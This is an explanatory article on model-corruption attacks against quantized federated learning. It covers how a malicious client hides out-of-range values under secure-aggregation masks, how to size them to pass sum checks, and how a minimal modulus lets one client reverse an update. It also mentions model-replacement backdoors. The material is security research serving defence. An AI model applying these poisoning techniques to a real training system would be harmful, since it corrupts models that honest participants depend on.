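# Model Corruption Attacks by Malicious Clients on Quantized Federated Learning

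## What is quantized federated learning, and how are clients' updates hidden?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only an update, a long list of numbers, to a central server, which combines the updates into a new shared model. In quantized federated learning, the clients round these numbers coarsely, often to −1, 0 or 1, because a neural network has so many of them that sending them at full precision takes too long. Many systems also use cryptography to hide each update, so that the server obtains only their sum. Combining quantization with hidden updates leaves the model open to corruption, because a malicious client can send 25 where the rules allow only −1, 0 and 1, and the server cannot inspect individual updates.

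### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They had phones in mind, and data such as typed messages and private photos. A round begins when the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model. Each chosen client then makes a few passes over its own examples with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the model's error. The clients send their results back, and the server takes a weighted average:

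$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all $K$ participating clients. If one client with 100 examples gets 0.5 for a parameter and another with 300 examples gets 0.1, the new shared value is 0.2.

An update can contain the model's parameters or a gradient, which is the vector of slopes of the error with respect to each parameter. If every client takes a single training step from the same starting point, either choice produces the same model, because averaging the gradients and then taking one step is equivalent to having each client take a step and averaging the results. The shared starting point matters. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two networks trained from different random starts gave a bad model,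 while averaging two trained from the same start gave a model better than either network.

Communication is the main bottleneck in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and treated the phones' computation as negligible by comparison. In *Ternary Compression for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2020) calculate that even a modest setup of 20 clients and a 25 MB model moves about 1 GB per round, counting uploads and downloads.

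### Rounding to two or three values

Most of that traffic consists of 32-bit numbers, but training still works with much less precise ones. To compare the main rounding rules, this section applies each one to the vector (0.8, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2).

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *TernGrad*, turn a gradient $g$ into a ternary one by multiplying a scale factor, the sign of each entry and a random bit:

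$$\tilde{g}_k = s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_k) \cdot b_k, \qquad s = \max_j |g_j|, \qquad P(b_k = 1) = \frac{|g_k|}{s}$$

For the example, $s$ is 0.8, and the four bits are 1 with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25. A typical draw gives (1, −1, 0, 0), which the server decodes as (0.8, −0.8, 0, 0). This is a poor copy of the original, but the rule is unbiased, meaning that each entry is correct on average. The second entry, for instance, becomes −0.8 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to −0.4. The errors therefore tend to cancel over many clients and many rounds. However, one huge entry inflates $s$ and sends nearly all the others to zero. To limit this, Wen and colleagues compute a separate scale factor for each layer of the network and first clip entries that lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from zero. On AlexNet, an image classifier, leaving out the clipping reduced accuracy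 by 3%.

T-FedAvg, the ternary version of federated averaging by Xu and colleagues, rounds parameters instead of gradients and does so without randomness. The client scales a layer's weights into the range from −1 to 1, then sets a threshold at a constant times their average absolute value. Weights above the threshold become 1, weights below its negative become −1, and the rest become 0. Dividing the example by 0.8 gives (1, −0.5, 0.125, −0.25), whose entries have an average absolute value of 0.469. With a constant of 0.7, the threshold is 0.328 and the result is again (1, −1, 0, 0). Each layer also has one scale factor, which the client trains with the rest of the network. The server multiplies the factors back in, averages the results, and rounds the average to three values again before sending it out, so downloads shrink as well and the 1 GB round drops to 65 MB.

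In Xu and colleagues' tests, which used ten clients with evenly mixed data, T-FedAvg was slightly more accurate than unquantized federated averaging. It reached 92.75% against 92.37% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 86.60% against 85.72% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Both networks were small, and the one for MNIST had only 24,330 parameters. Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that their rule is unbiased, but it shows only that weights spread evenly around zero still average zero after rounding. TernGrad's guarantee is stronger because it holds for each entry.

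Binary neural networks restrict each weight to two values, which are 1 and −1 in *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning with Binary Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and Yang, 2021). The example becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). A weight that can only flip cannot accumulate small training steps, so the client keeps a hidden real number for each weight, adds the steps to that number, and uses its sign as the weight. The client sends the server only the signs and one scale factor per layer, not the hidden numbers. After the server averages the signs, each client uses the result to estimate the average of all clients' hidden numbers and corrects its own accordingly.

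A one-bit update can also be unbiased. Ben-Itzhak, Vargaftik and colleagues, in *ScionFL*, use stochastic quantization with two scale factors, the smallest entry $s_{min}$ and the largest entry $s_{max}$. The client sends a bit $\sigma_i$ for each entry $x_i$, and the receiver decodes it as one of the two extremes:

$$P(\sigma_i = 1) = \frac{x_i - s_{min}}{s_{max} - s_{min}}, \qquad \hat{x}_i = s_{min} + \sigma_i\,(s_{max} - s_{min})$$

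In the example, the extremes are −0.4 and 0.8, so the first bit is always 1 and the second is always 0. The third bit is 1 with probability 5/12, which makes its decoded value average 0.1, the original value.

At full precision the four entries take 128 bits. The TernGrad version takes 40 bits, 8 for the entries and 32 for the scale factor. The one-bit version takes 68 bits, 4 for the entries and 64 for its two extremes. Because the vector is so short, the scale factors cancel much of the saving. The 24,330 parameters of the MNIST network take 778,560 bits at full precision. With a single set of scale factors, they take 48,692 bits as ternary entries and 24,394 as one-bit entries, reductions of about 16 and 32 times. A perfect code for three values would need only 1.58 bits per entry, and Wen and colleagues put the best possible ternary saving at 20.18 times.

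### What a single update gives away

The clients keep their data at home, but an update can contain much of it. The simplest case takes a few lines of calculus. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Additive Encryption and Quantization for Privacy Preserving Federated Deep Learning*, consider a single artificial neuron with output $h$, correct answer $y$, weights $w_i$, bias $b$ and a squared error. Its gradient with respect to weight $k$ is

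$$g_k = 2\,(h - y)\;\sigma'\!\left(\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right) x_k$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the neuron's activation function. Everything in front of $x_k$ is one number, the same for all $k$. The gradient is therefore the input itself times a constant, and if the input was a photograph, whoever holds the gradient holds the photograph at a different contrast. McMahan and colleagues give a similar case for text: with a model that simply registers which words occur, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient are the words its user typed.

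Deeper networks mix their inputs more thoroughly, and people long thought their gradients were safe to share. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token. Attacks of this kind start from a guessed input, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the client's. More recent attacks can work without guessing. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94–100% of batches of up to 128 ImageNet photographs by only observing one round's gradients from an honestly trained network. However, in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), three object-detection networks resisted inversion when the clients computed their updates in ordinary training mode. The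 risk still depends on details of the model and the training that few clients could check themselves.

Quantization alone is not enough protection. Xu and colleagues suggested that ternary weights would enhance privacy by making the model harder to reverse-engineer, but *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) reconstructed recognizable images from 3-bit gradients and even from the gradients' signs alone. The images from signs lost contrast because a sign carries no magnitude, but the main object and background layout were still visible.

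### Masks that cancel in the sum

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to compute their average. Secure aggregation protocols give it that sum and hide the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) describes the best-known protocol. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its entry and the other subtracts from its own. All arithmetic wraps around at a modulus $R$, as hours do on a clock.

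Suppose clients A, B and C hold the ternary entries 1, −1 and 1, and $R$ is 16. A and B agree on the mask 5, A and C on 12, and B and C on 9.

- A sends 1 + 5 + 12 = 18, which wraps round to 2.
- B sends −1 − 5 + 9 = 3.
- C sends 1 − 12 − 9 = −20, which wraps round to 12.

The server adds 2, 3 and 12 to get 17, which wraps to 1, the correct value of 1 − 1 + 1. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing about A's entry from the 2 that A sent, because any entry could have produced a 2 under some choice of masks, and all those choices are equally likely. A negative sum wraps to a number near the top of the range (−2 becomes 14, for instance), and the server can read it correctly as long as $R$ is large enough to keep positive and negative sums from overlapping.

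A real update needs a mask for each of its entries, so the clients agree on short seeds and expand them into long random vectors. Phones that drop out partway are harder to handle, because their masks stay in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues have each client distribute pieces of its secret key among the others, so that the remaining clients can help the server rebuild the missing masks. A second, private mask protects a client whose update was only late. With 1,024 clients and updates of a million 16-bit entries, the protocol transmits about 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unmasked. With 500 clients and 100,000 entries, the server's computing time rose from 2 seconds without dropouts to 143 seconds when 30% of the clients dropped out. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this rebuilding of masks as the main obstacle to serving many users.

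Additive homomorphic encryption also hides individual updates. The server combines the clients' encrypted updates into an encryption of their sum, which the holders of the secret key then decrypt. With several servers, as in ScionFL, each client splits its update into random-looking shares, from which the servers jointly compute the sum. Individual updates stay private as long as at least one server is uncompromised. Masking is still attractive for long vectors because, as *Flamingo* (2023) points out, the server does little more than the addition it would do anyway, whereas homomorphically encrypting and decrypting such vectors takes a great deal of computation.

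Adding up hidden −1s, 0s and 1s does not give the sum of the clients' updates if each client's 1 stands for a different amount. Wen and colleagues therefore have all workers use the largest scale factor among them, so the sum of $N$ ternary entries can take at most $2N + 1$ values. According to Ben-Itzhak and colleagues, sharing scale factors this way requires an extra exchange before the round, reveals the extreme values, and increases the rounding error. They also consider a shortcut from earlier work, which averages the bits and the scale factors separately and multiplies the two averages. This can introduce error. For example, if one client sends 1 with scale factor 0.8 and another sends −1 with scale factor 0.2, the true average is 0.3 but the shortcut gives 0. In their simulations, the extra error was minor when the clients transformed their vectors to even out the entries before rounding,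 but there is no proof that the result stays unbiased.

### Who attacks, and in what setting

*MUD-PQFed* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out the threat model that most work on this subject uses. An attacker controls some of the clients and can make them send any values. The other clients and the server are honest-but-curious, meaning they follow the protocol but would try to extract private data from whatever they receive. The attacker's goal is model corruption, which makes the shared model perform badly in general. A backdoor attack would instead make the model give a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs.

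Ben-Itzhak and colleagues trust the server more than the clients because a company caught cheating stands to lose its reputation and a good deal of money, while whoever controls one phone among millions has much less reason to follow the protocol. Clients' privacy depends on this assumption, since they also cite attacks in which a malicious server reconstructs training data despite secure aggregation, by controlling which clients take part and what they receive. Attacks are easier for malicious clients, because the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues does not check that an input lies within any bounds.

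Ma and colleagues assume a fixed group of institutions, such as hospitals, that all join every round. ScionFL is designed for thousands or millions of phones, from which the server draws a new random selection each round and which may drop out at any moment or contribute only once. Identifying the sender of bad updates is more useful with hospitals, because the sender will be back in the next round and the others can exclude or penalize it. A phone may never return, and identifying it afterwards does little for the round it has already spoiled.

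## How can one client corrupt the model with out-of-range values?

In the attack that Ma and colleagues describe, a malicious client rounds its update to −1, 0 and 1 like the other clients, but adds a large number, such as 50, to some of the entries before masking the update. The masks cancel in the sum as usual, and the 50 remains. If clients A, B and C hold the entries 1, −1 and 1 and A adds 50, the server obtains 51 instead of 1, provided the modulus is large enough that 51 does not wrap around. The average rises from 0.33 to 17. The attacker does not need training data, and does not need to know the other updates or what the altered entries do in the network.

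### How far one addition moves the average

Suppose $n$ clients with equal weight each send one entry and the server computes the mean. If one client changes its entry by some amount, the mean changes by that amount divided by $n$. A client that keeps to the rules can change a ternary entry by at most 2, by switching from −1 to 1. A client that ignores the rules can add any number $v$:

$$\Delta_{\text{allowed}} \le \frac{2}{n}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out of range}} = \frac{v}{n}$$

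One client that adds $v$ therefore moves the entry as far as $v/2$ clients would by switching from −1 to 1. With 25 clients and $v = 50$, the mean moves by 2, the full distance from −1 to 1, whereas one client switching between allowed values could move it by at most 0.08. If all 25 clients had agreed on −1, the result would be 1. If they had agreed on 1, it would be 3, which no combination of honest clients could produce.

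With 100 clients, the same addition moves the mean by 0.5, while an allowed change moves it by 0.02. A mean of −0.2 becomes 0.3 and changes sign, but a mean of −0.9, where nearly all the clients agree, becomes −0.4 and stays negative.

| Clients | Largest allowed shift of the mean | Shift from adding 25 | Shift from adding 50 | Addition that shifts the mean by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 8 |
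| 25 | 0.08 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,000 |

A fixed addition has less effect on the model as more clients join, but the attacker can compensate by choosing a larger one. Sending 2,000 takes no more effort than sending 50, so having many clients offers little protection unless something else limits the size of the entries.

Real systems may weight clients or scale the average, which changes the numbers but not the comparison. If the server weights clients by how many examples they hold, a client with a tenth of the data moves the mean by $v/10$, however many other clients there are. If the server multiplies the averaged entries by a scale factor, the honest and malicious parts change by the same factor.

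A server can limit how large a corrupted weight becomes by rounding the average again before sending it out, as in Xu and colleagues' T-FedAvg scheme. By default, that server turns averages above 0.05 into 1, averages below −0.05 into −1, and the rest into 0. Ma and colleagues build on this scheme but do not specify whether their server rounds again. If a server applied the threshold directly to the averaged ternary entries, a malicious client could turn any entry into 1, whatever the honest clients had sent, by adding a value slightly larger than the number of clients. With 25 clients, adding 27 would be enough. With 100 clients, adding 50 would leave entries with an honest mean below −0.55 at −1 and turn nearly all the others into 1.

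### Why a few hundred weights are enough

In the main experiment, the attacker alters only 600 of the model's 24,330 parameters, or 2.5%. The model is the small network that Xu and colleagues used for handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons. There are 30 × 20 = 600 connections between those layers, which matches the size of the attacked layer. Everything the network computes about an image must pass through these connections to reach the output.

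Each of the 20 neurons in the second hidden layer adds up the 30 outputs $a_i$ of the first, multiplied by its own weights $W_{ij}$. If an attack shifts all the weights by the same amount $c$, neuron $j$ computes

$$z_j' = \sum_i (W_{ij} + c)\,a_i = z_j + c\sum_i a_i$$

The extra term is the same for all 20 neurons. It is never negative when $c$ is positive, because the network's ReLU activation function replaces negative outputs with zero. Suppose ten of the 30 first-layer neurons output 1 and the others output 0. Without the attack, a neuron with ternary weights then computes a value between −10 and 10, usually much closer to zero because positive and negative weights partly cancel. With $c = 2$, the attack adds 20 to every neuron's value. The differences between neurons, which the output layer uses to tell a 3 from an 8, are now small compared with the 20 added to all of them.

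The output layer receives nearly the same large number from each of the 20 neurons, so it tends to give the highest score to the digit with the largest total of incoming weights, regardless of the image. If the server rounds all 600 weights to 1, the 20 neurons compute exactly the same sum. At worst, before the honest clients begin to retrain the model, the network would give the same answer for every image and be right about 10% of the time on ten digits.

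### The experiments

Ma and colleagues ran each of their main tests for 30 rounds and split the training images among the clients in equal, evenly mixed shares. The malicious client altered its update only in rounds 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. Without an attack, the ternary system converged to about 92.75% accuracy on MNIST and the binary system to about 90.1%.

| Data and type of update | Parameters altered | Share of model | Added to each |
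|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ternary | 600 of 24,330 | 2.5% | 50, or a random number from 20 to 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ternary | 18,432 of 1,166,176 | 1.6% | random, 20 to 30 |
| MNIST, binary | 1,000 of 82,242 | 1.2% | random, 20 to 30 |

In the first test, one client added 50 to each of the 600 parameters. Accuracy fell sharply, and fell further when fewer clients took part, as the formula $v/n$ predicts. The random additions of 20 to 30 shift the mean roughly half as much, by 0.8 to 1.2 with 25 clients. They still reduced accuracy considerably, and in most of the runs on MNIST it did not recover. With two attackers the shift doubles, and the attack in round 6 alone ruined the model in every case.

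The preprint shows accuracy under attack only as curves, with no numbers in the text for the drop. In 2023, Ma and colleagues published a journal version in *Computers & Security* that adds experiments on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

"Did not recover" also has a narrow meaning here. The attacks came every five rounds and the runs ended at round 30, so the honest clients never had more than four undisturbed rounds to repair the model. The experiments show that an attacker who returns regularly can keep the model unusable, but not whether a single attack would leave lasting damage if the honest clients could train for another 20 or 50 rounds.

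On CIFAR-10, one malicious client also greatly reduced the accuracy, but the model could still recover, even with two attackers. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the small share of parameters that each attacker altered, 1.6%. That explanation is doubtful, because altering an even smaller share, 1.2%, corrupted the model in the binary test. The CIFAR-10 model is a convolutional network with about 48 times as many parameters as the ternary MNIST network, so the position of the altered layer and the structure around it could matter at least as much as the layer's share of the parameters.

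The binary test follows the system of Yang and colleagues, in which clients estimate their hidden numbers from the average of everyone's signs. That average cannot exceed 1 if all clients are honest. If one of ten clients adds 25, the average rises by 2.5, so the estimates start from a value that honest clients could not produce.

Small violations did much less harm. When the malicious client altered 140 parameters by 6 each, accuracy barely changed, and Ma and colleagues note that a few more rounds of training can repair damage of this size once the attack stops. This is hard to reconcile with their opening illustration, in which a client changes a −1 to −5 and prevents the model from converging. With 25 clients, that change moves the mean of one entry by 0.16, only twice the largest shift allowed values could cause. To ruin a model, an attacker therefore has to send out-of-range values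 for enough entries, and change them by an amount that is large compared with the number of clients.

### The control, and what it leaves out

To find out whether the out-of-range values were responsible, Ma and colleagues also tested attackers who sent only the allowed values −1, 0 and 1. Up to five of 25 clients sent these values at random for the same 600 parameters in the same five rounds. Accuracy did not drop, even when five attackers made up 20% of the clients.

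If each of the three values is equally likely, the five attackers' entries average zero in expectation, and their contribution to the mean of all 25 clients typically varies by about 0.07 in either direction. Where the 20 honest clients average 0.5, the overall mean is about 0.4, give or take 0.07, so the entry keeps its sign and most of its size. A single client that adds 50 to the same entry moves the mean by 2.

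However, the two attacks differ in direction as well as size. The out-of-range attacker pushed all 600 weights in the same direction, while the five in-range attackers pushed them in random directions that mostly cancelled out. A closer comparison would have had all five send the same value in every altered entry. If the honest clients average 0.2 on an entry and the attackers all send −1, the mean drops to −0.04 and changes sign. Coordinated attackers can therefore reverse the entries on which honest clients are nearly evenly divided, using only allowed values. The control shows that random noise from a fifth of the clients is harmless in this small network, but it does not test attackers who choose their allowed values carefully.

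Ma and colleagues also ran the attack on plaintext updates, without masks. Masking does not change the sum, so the server computes the same corrupted model with or without masks, as long as the total does not wrap round. But the plaintext runs cannot test whether a particular cryptographic protocol would accept the out-of-range values.

### Does low precision make the attack easier?

A single client can do the same damage to a plain average of full-precision updates, as researchers had proved five years before the preprint. Ma and colleagues describe this kind of corruption as unique to quantized federated learning, and *Towards Securing Quantized Deep Learning* (Ma, 2024) presents it among the security weaknesses of quantized models. The out-of-range value itself is particular to quantization, because quantization sets the range.

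Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied training with machines that may behave arbitrarily, which computer scientists call Byzantine. They considered every rule that combines the clients' vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ by multiplying each by a fixed non-zero number $\lambda_i$ and adding the results. An ordinary average is the case in which each $\lambda_i$ is $1/n$. Suppose the last client wants the outcome to be some vector $U$. It sends

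$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i$$

The second part cancels everything the other clients sent, and the first part becomes $U$ after the server multiplies it by $\lambda_n$. For example, if 24 honest clients send entries that add up to 6 and the attacker wants the average of all 25 to be −3, it sends −81, which makes the total −75 and the average −3. One client can therefore control the whole result, regardless of the precision of the numbers.

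This exact version requires the attacker to know what the others send, which masks prevent. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model can do without that knowledge, because any sufficiently large vector will do. Even an attacker with a more precise goal can come close, as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed with a method they call model replacement. In their system, the server adds up the changes that the participants made to the current model $G$, multiplies the total by $\eta/n$, where $n$ is the total number of participants and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and applies the result to $G$. An attacker who wants to replace $G$ with a model $X$ submits

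$$\tilde{L} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G) + G$$

The attacker multiplies its change by $n/\eta$, which cancels the server's multiplication by $\eta/n$. The honest clients' changes are still in the sum, but they mostly cancel out once the model is close to convergence. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, $n/\eta$ was 100. With that factor, if a weight in the current model is 0.5 and the attacker wants it to be 0.3, the attacker submits −19.5, a change of −20 that the server shrinks to −0.2. An attacker who does not know $n/\eta$ can increase its multiplier from round to round and measure the effect on the shared model.

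They tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2.7 million parameters and on a word predictor trained on posts from 83,293 Reddit users. One attacker taking part in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without lowering accuracy on the main task. Planting a backdoor is harder than corrupting the model, because the replacement model has to keep working well on everything else. An attacker who can do this can therefore also corrupt the model.

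They also ran a comparison similar to Ma and colleagues' control, in which the attacker trained on poisoned examples but did not scale up its update, and a single round of this attack failed. In the word-prediction task, eight attackers who scaled their updates achieved a backdoor accuracy of 50%, while unscaled data poisoning would have needed 400 attackers to match that. With or without quantization, the attack is powerful mainly because one client can put such large numbers into the average.

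Quantization changes what counts as suspicious. A full-precision weight has no natural limit, and honest clients with unusual data can produce unusual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this by training their malicious model both to contain the backdoor and to resemble honest models, and it got past even fairly sophisticated anomaly detectors. By contrast, anyone who sees a ternary entry of 25 knows that the client broke the rules. Ma and colleagues regard the small set of allowed values as an accidental security benefit when the server can read the updates.

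An ordinary ternary message uses two bits per entry, which can distinguish only four values, so a client could not send an entry of 25. It could inflate the scale factor instead, but the server would see that too. Masking gives each entry more bits, because the modulus has to leave room for the sum, which can take 51 values with 25 ternary clients. A client can therefore use a masked entry to send values that quantization was supposed to exclude.

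The attack is thus possible because no limit is enforced on the values a client can send, not because of low precision. Without such a limit, every client has unlimited influence on an average. Quantization sets a very tight limit, but it goes unenforced when the updates are hidden.

### The same problem in private statistics

This problem arose in collecting statistics from phones and electricity meters before anyone combined masks with ternary networks. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) gives the example of a phone maker that wants to know how many of its phones have a sensitive app installed. Each phone encrypts a 1 if it has the app and a 0 otherwise, and the servers decrypt only the total. A malicious phone can instead encrypt a large number $v$ and raise the count by $v$. If 10,000 phones have the app, one phone that sends 10,000 doubles the result. An app's developer has a reason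 to do this, since a higher count could put the app on the front page of the app store.

An older method, randomized response, does not have this weakness. Each phone flips its bit with some probability below one half, so that no single answer is reliable, and sends the result in the open. The vendor can see that every answer is a 0 or a 1, so a malicious phone can change the total by at most 1. But the method gives weaker privacy or a less accurate count. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh consider a million phones, 1% of which have the app, and a flipping probability of 49%. The 10,000 phones with the app raise the expected total by only 200, while the random flips make it vary by about 500. About a third of the time, the vendor would wrongly conclude that no phone has the app. The vendor also has to multiply by 50 to correct for the flips, so a single false answer moves the final estimate by 50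 phones rather than 1.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call a system robust if malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their own data. If the system allows speeds from 0 to 200 km/h, a car should not be able to report 100,000, but nothing can stop it from reporting 150 when it is standing still. Similarly, a robust system with ternary updates would block a client from sending 25, but could not stop it from sending 1 where its training gave −1. Out-of-range values can do more damage in federated learning than in a survey, because the corrupted total becomes the starting point for every client's next round of training.

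Smart metering has the same conflict between privacy and checking. Ma and colleagues adapted their detection protocol from *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Probabilistic Range Validation* (Dekker and Erkin, 2021), which points out that many private aggregation schemes assume that all users follow the rules. Customers who tamper with their meters to lower their bills break this assumption, and the utility can't catch them by checking individual readings because the scheme hides those readings.

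An earlier scheme by Kursawe compares the sum of the hidden readings with a total that the aggregator already knows. A mismatch shows that someone cheated, but not who. Federated learning cannot use even this check, because the server has no independent way to know what the updates should sum to.

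## Why does hiding the updates make the attack hard to detect?

When the server can see each client's ternary update, it can stop the attack with one comparison per entry. It rejects any update that contains something other than −1, 0 or 1, and can identify the client that sent it. For the MNIST network this takes 24,330 comparisons per client, which is negligible next to the training. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied LDP-FL, a system in which every entry must take one of two values. They restricted their attackers to those two values because the server could easily detect and discard anything else.

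Masking prevents this check. In the earlier example with three clients and a modulus of 16, client A masked its entry of 1 and sent 2. If A first adds 50 to the entry, it sends 4 instead. Both numbers look random, so the server cannot tell that A's entry has changed, though it can still check the sum. CommIT's *The Byzantine Threat Model*, a chapter of an online textbook, concludes that this kind of masking provides no defence against malicious clients.

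### What a check of the sum misses

Ma and colleagues consider 100 clients who send binary entries of 0 or 1. Each sum must then lie between 0 and 100, and a server that reads 130 knows that someone cheated. But if the other 99 clients' entries add up to $h$, the check accepts any value $v$ from the last client that satisfies

$$-h \le v \le 100 - h$$

If $h$ is 10, a malicious client can send 90. The server then receives a total of 100, as if every client had sent 1, and the mean rises from about 0.1 to 1. This gives the malicious client as much influence as 90 clients. A second attacker would add almost nothing, because the two together could still send only about 90 without exceeding the limit.

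A larger malicious value can pass the check when there are more clients. Dekker and Erkin derive the limits for a group of $b$ clients whose values must lie between $min$ and $max$. A single malicious value never fails the check if it is at most $max$, and always fails if it exceeds $b(max - min) + min$. Between these limits, the outcome depends on what the other clients send. In their example, honest values range from 5 to 15 and average 10. A malicious value then has about an even chance of passing if it is 20 in a group of two or 60 in a group of ten.

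For 25 ternary clients, the upper limit is 49. In the main attack of the previous section, one client added 50 to each of 600 entries. A sum check would catch this if the modulus leaves room for impossible sums, because adding 50 brings an entry's sum above 25 unless all 25 clients would have sent −1. With 100 clients, the same addition passes wherever the sum would otherwise have been 50 or less. The accuracy losses in that test therefore do not show how much damage an attacker can do while keeping every sum possible. Such an attacker can push the mean of a ternary entry no further than −1 or 1.

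An attacker can still reverse the training while staying within that limit. In CommIT's example, one of 100 clients sends −100 times the mean of the honest updates. The other 99 updates add up to 99 times that mean, so the total is the mean with its sign reversed, and the model takes a small step in the wrong direction. If honest entries lie between −1 and 1, so does every entry of this total, far inside the possible range of −100 to 100.

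### Predicting where there is room

To use the room without exceeding it, an attacker has to know roughly what the other clients will send. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacker first estimate each entry and then alter those that most clients are likely to set to 0. In a binary system, these entries leave the most room for an increase. In a ternary system, the entries that most clients set to −1 leave the most room for an increase, while an entry whose sum is near 0 leaves equal room in both directions.

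These are also the entries on which the honest clients agree. A single client can therefore reverse a near-unanimous entry by sending a well-chosen out-of-range value, which a few attackers limited to allowed values could not do.

Ma and colleagues do not measure how accurate such estimates would be. Their accuracy depends largely on what the server sends back after each round. If clients upload binary weights and download the exact averages, the attacker can infer from a value of 0.1 that about 10 of 100 clients sent a 1. Late in training, when few weights still change, a similar number will probably do so in the next round. If the server rounds the average to three values, the attacker learns much less, because −1 could mean that all the clients chose −1 or that slightly more of them chose −1 than 1. Gradients are harder than weights to predict from the shared model because they can change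 direction from one round to the next.

An attacker can also estimate the honest clients' updates by training normally on its own data for a round and assuming that the others obtained something similar. In one of Wang and colleagues' methods, the attackers do this and then calculate what they must send to reach a chosen model. With two attackers among 20 clients, this method raised the error on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, to 90%, the level of random guessing. Attackers who only trained in the wrong direction raised it to about 55%. The estimate alone does not explain the difference, because the more damaging method also scaled up the malicious updates. The estimate was also easy to make in this test because the clients' data were nearly identical in composition.

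The attacker does not need to predict the honest clients' sum exactly, because it can leave a margin. Suppose that each of 99 honest clients independently sends a 1 with probability 0.1. Their sum averages about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the attacker sends 90 in each of 600 such entries, some of the totals will almost certainly exceed 100. If it sends 75 instead, the chance that any of the 600 totals exceeds 100 is well under 1%, and the means still rise from 0.1 to about 0.85.

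### An impossible sum names nobody

If an attacker exceeds the limit, the server can detect that someone cheated but not who, because any of the 100 clients could have caused the 130 it reads. It can discard the round, which also throws away the work of the 99 honest clients, but it cannot exclude the attacker from the next one.

Discarding rounds gives the attacker another way to stop the training. In a fixed group of hospitals, one member can make the server discard every round by sending an impossible value each time. With phones, the attackers change from round to round, but they can still get many rounds discarded. If 1% of all phones are malicious and the server picks 100 at random, 63% of rounds include at least one malicious phone.

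The server could instead discard only the entries with impossible sums. In the MNIST attack, it would keep 97.5% of the parameters, but the other 600 are all of the connections between the two hidden layers, so those connections would no longer be updated. Replacing an impossible sum with the nearest possible one would be worse, since a sum of 130 would become 100, the most a careful attacker could have achieved.

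Identifying a malicious client requires some information about individual clients, which reduces their privacy. If the server repeated the round without one client and the others sent the same values again, subtracting the second sum from the first would reveal that client's update. Dekker and Erkin describe two schemes for other kinds of private data collection that also reveal individual values. In one, the aggregator receives a random subset of the private values along with the group sums. In the other, when a group's sum is out of range, the aggregator shuffles the group's encrypted values and has a randomly chosen member decrypt them and report the illegal ones. If that member colludes with the aggregator, the two can read every value in the group. Dekker and Erkin's own protocol compares the sums of overlapping groups instead.

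### How the modulus decides what a check can find

A sum check works only if the server can receive an impossible sum, and the most economical choice of modulus rules this out. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the smallest modulus that prevents honest sums from wrapping round. For $n$ clients whose entries take $R_U$ different values, numbered from 0, it is

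$$R = n\,(R_U - 1) + 1$$

With 25 ternary clients, $R$ is 51, which is the number of possible sums from −25 to 25. Every number the server can receive therefore decodes as a possible sum, so the check passes whatever a malicious client sends.

The same modulus makes the attack from the previous section nearly harmless. Arithmetic wraps around at 51, so adding 50 is the same as subtracting 1, and the mean moves by −0.04 instead of 2. But the attacker can do more damage by adding 25. An honest sum of 10 then becomes 35, which the server decodes as −16, and an honest sum of −10 becomes 15. Every positive sum turns negative, and every negative sum turns positive except −25, which becomes 0. One client can therefore reverse nearly the whole update without predicting anything or risking an impossible sum.

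These consequences follow from the arithmetic, not from an experiment. Bonawitz and colleagues do not discuss them and assume that all users follow the protocol. Ma and colleagues' plaintext runs had no modulus, so they did not test these consequences.

A larger modulus makes checks possible but also allows more extreme results if the server does not carry them out. For 25 ternary clients:

| Modulus | Received values that would reveal cheating | Effect of adding 50 | Most extreme mean the server can decode |
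|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | none | −1 | 1 |
| 64 | 13 of 64 | −14 | 1.28 |
| 256 | 205 of 256 | +50 | 5.12 |
| 65,536 | 65,485 of 65,536 | +50 | 1,311 |

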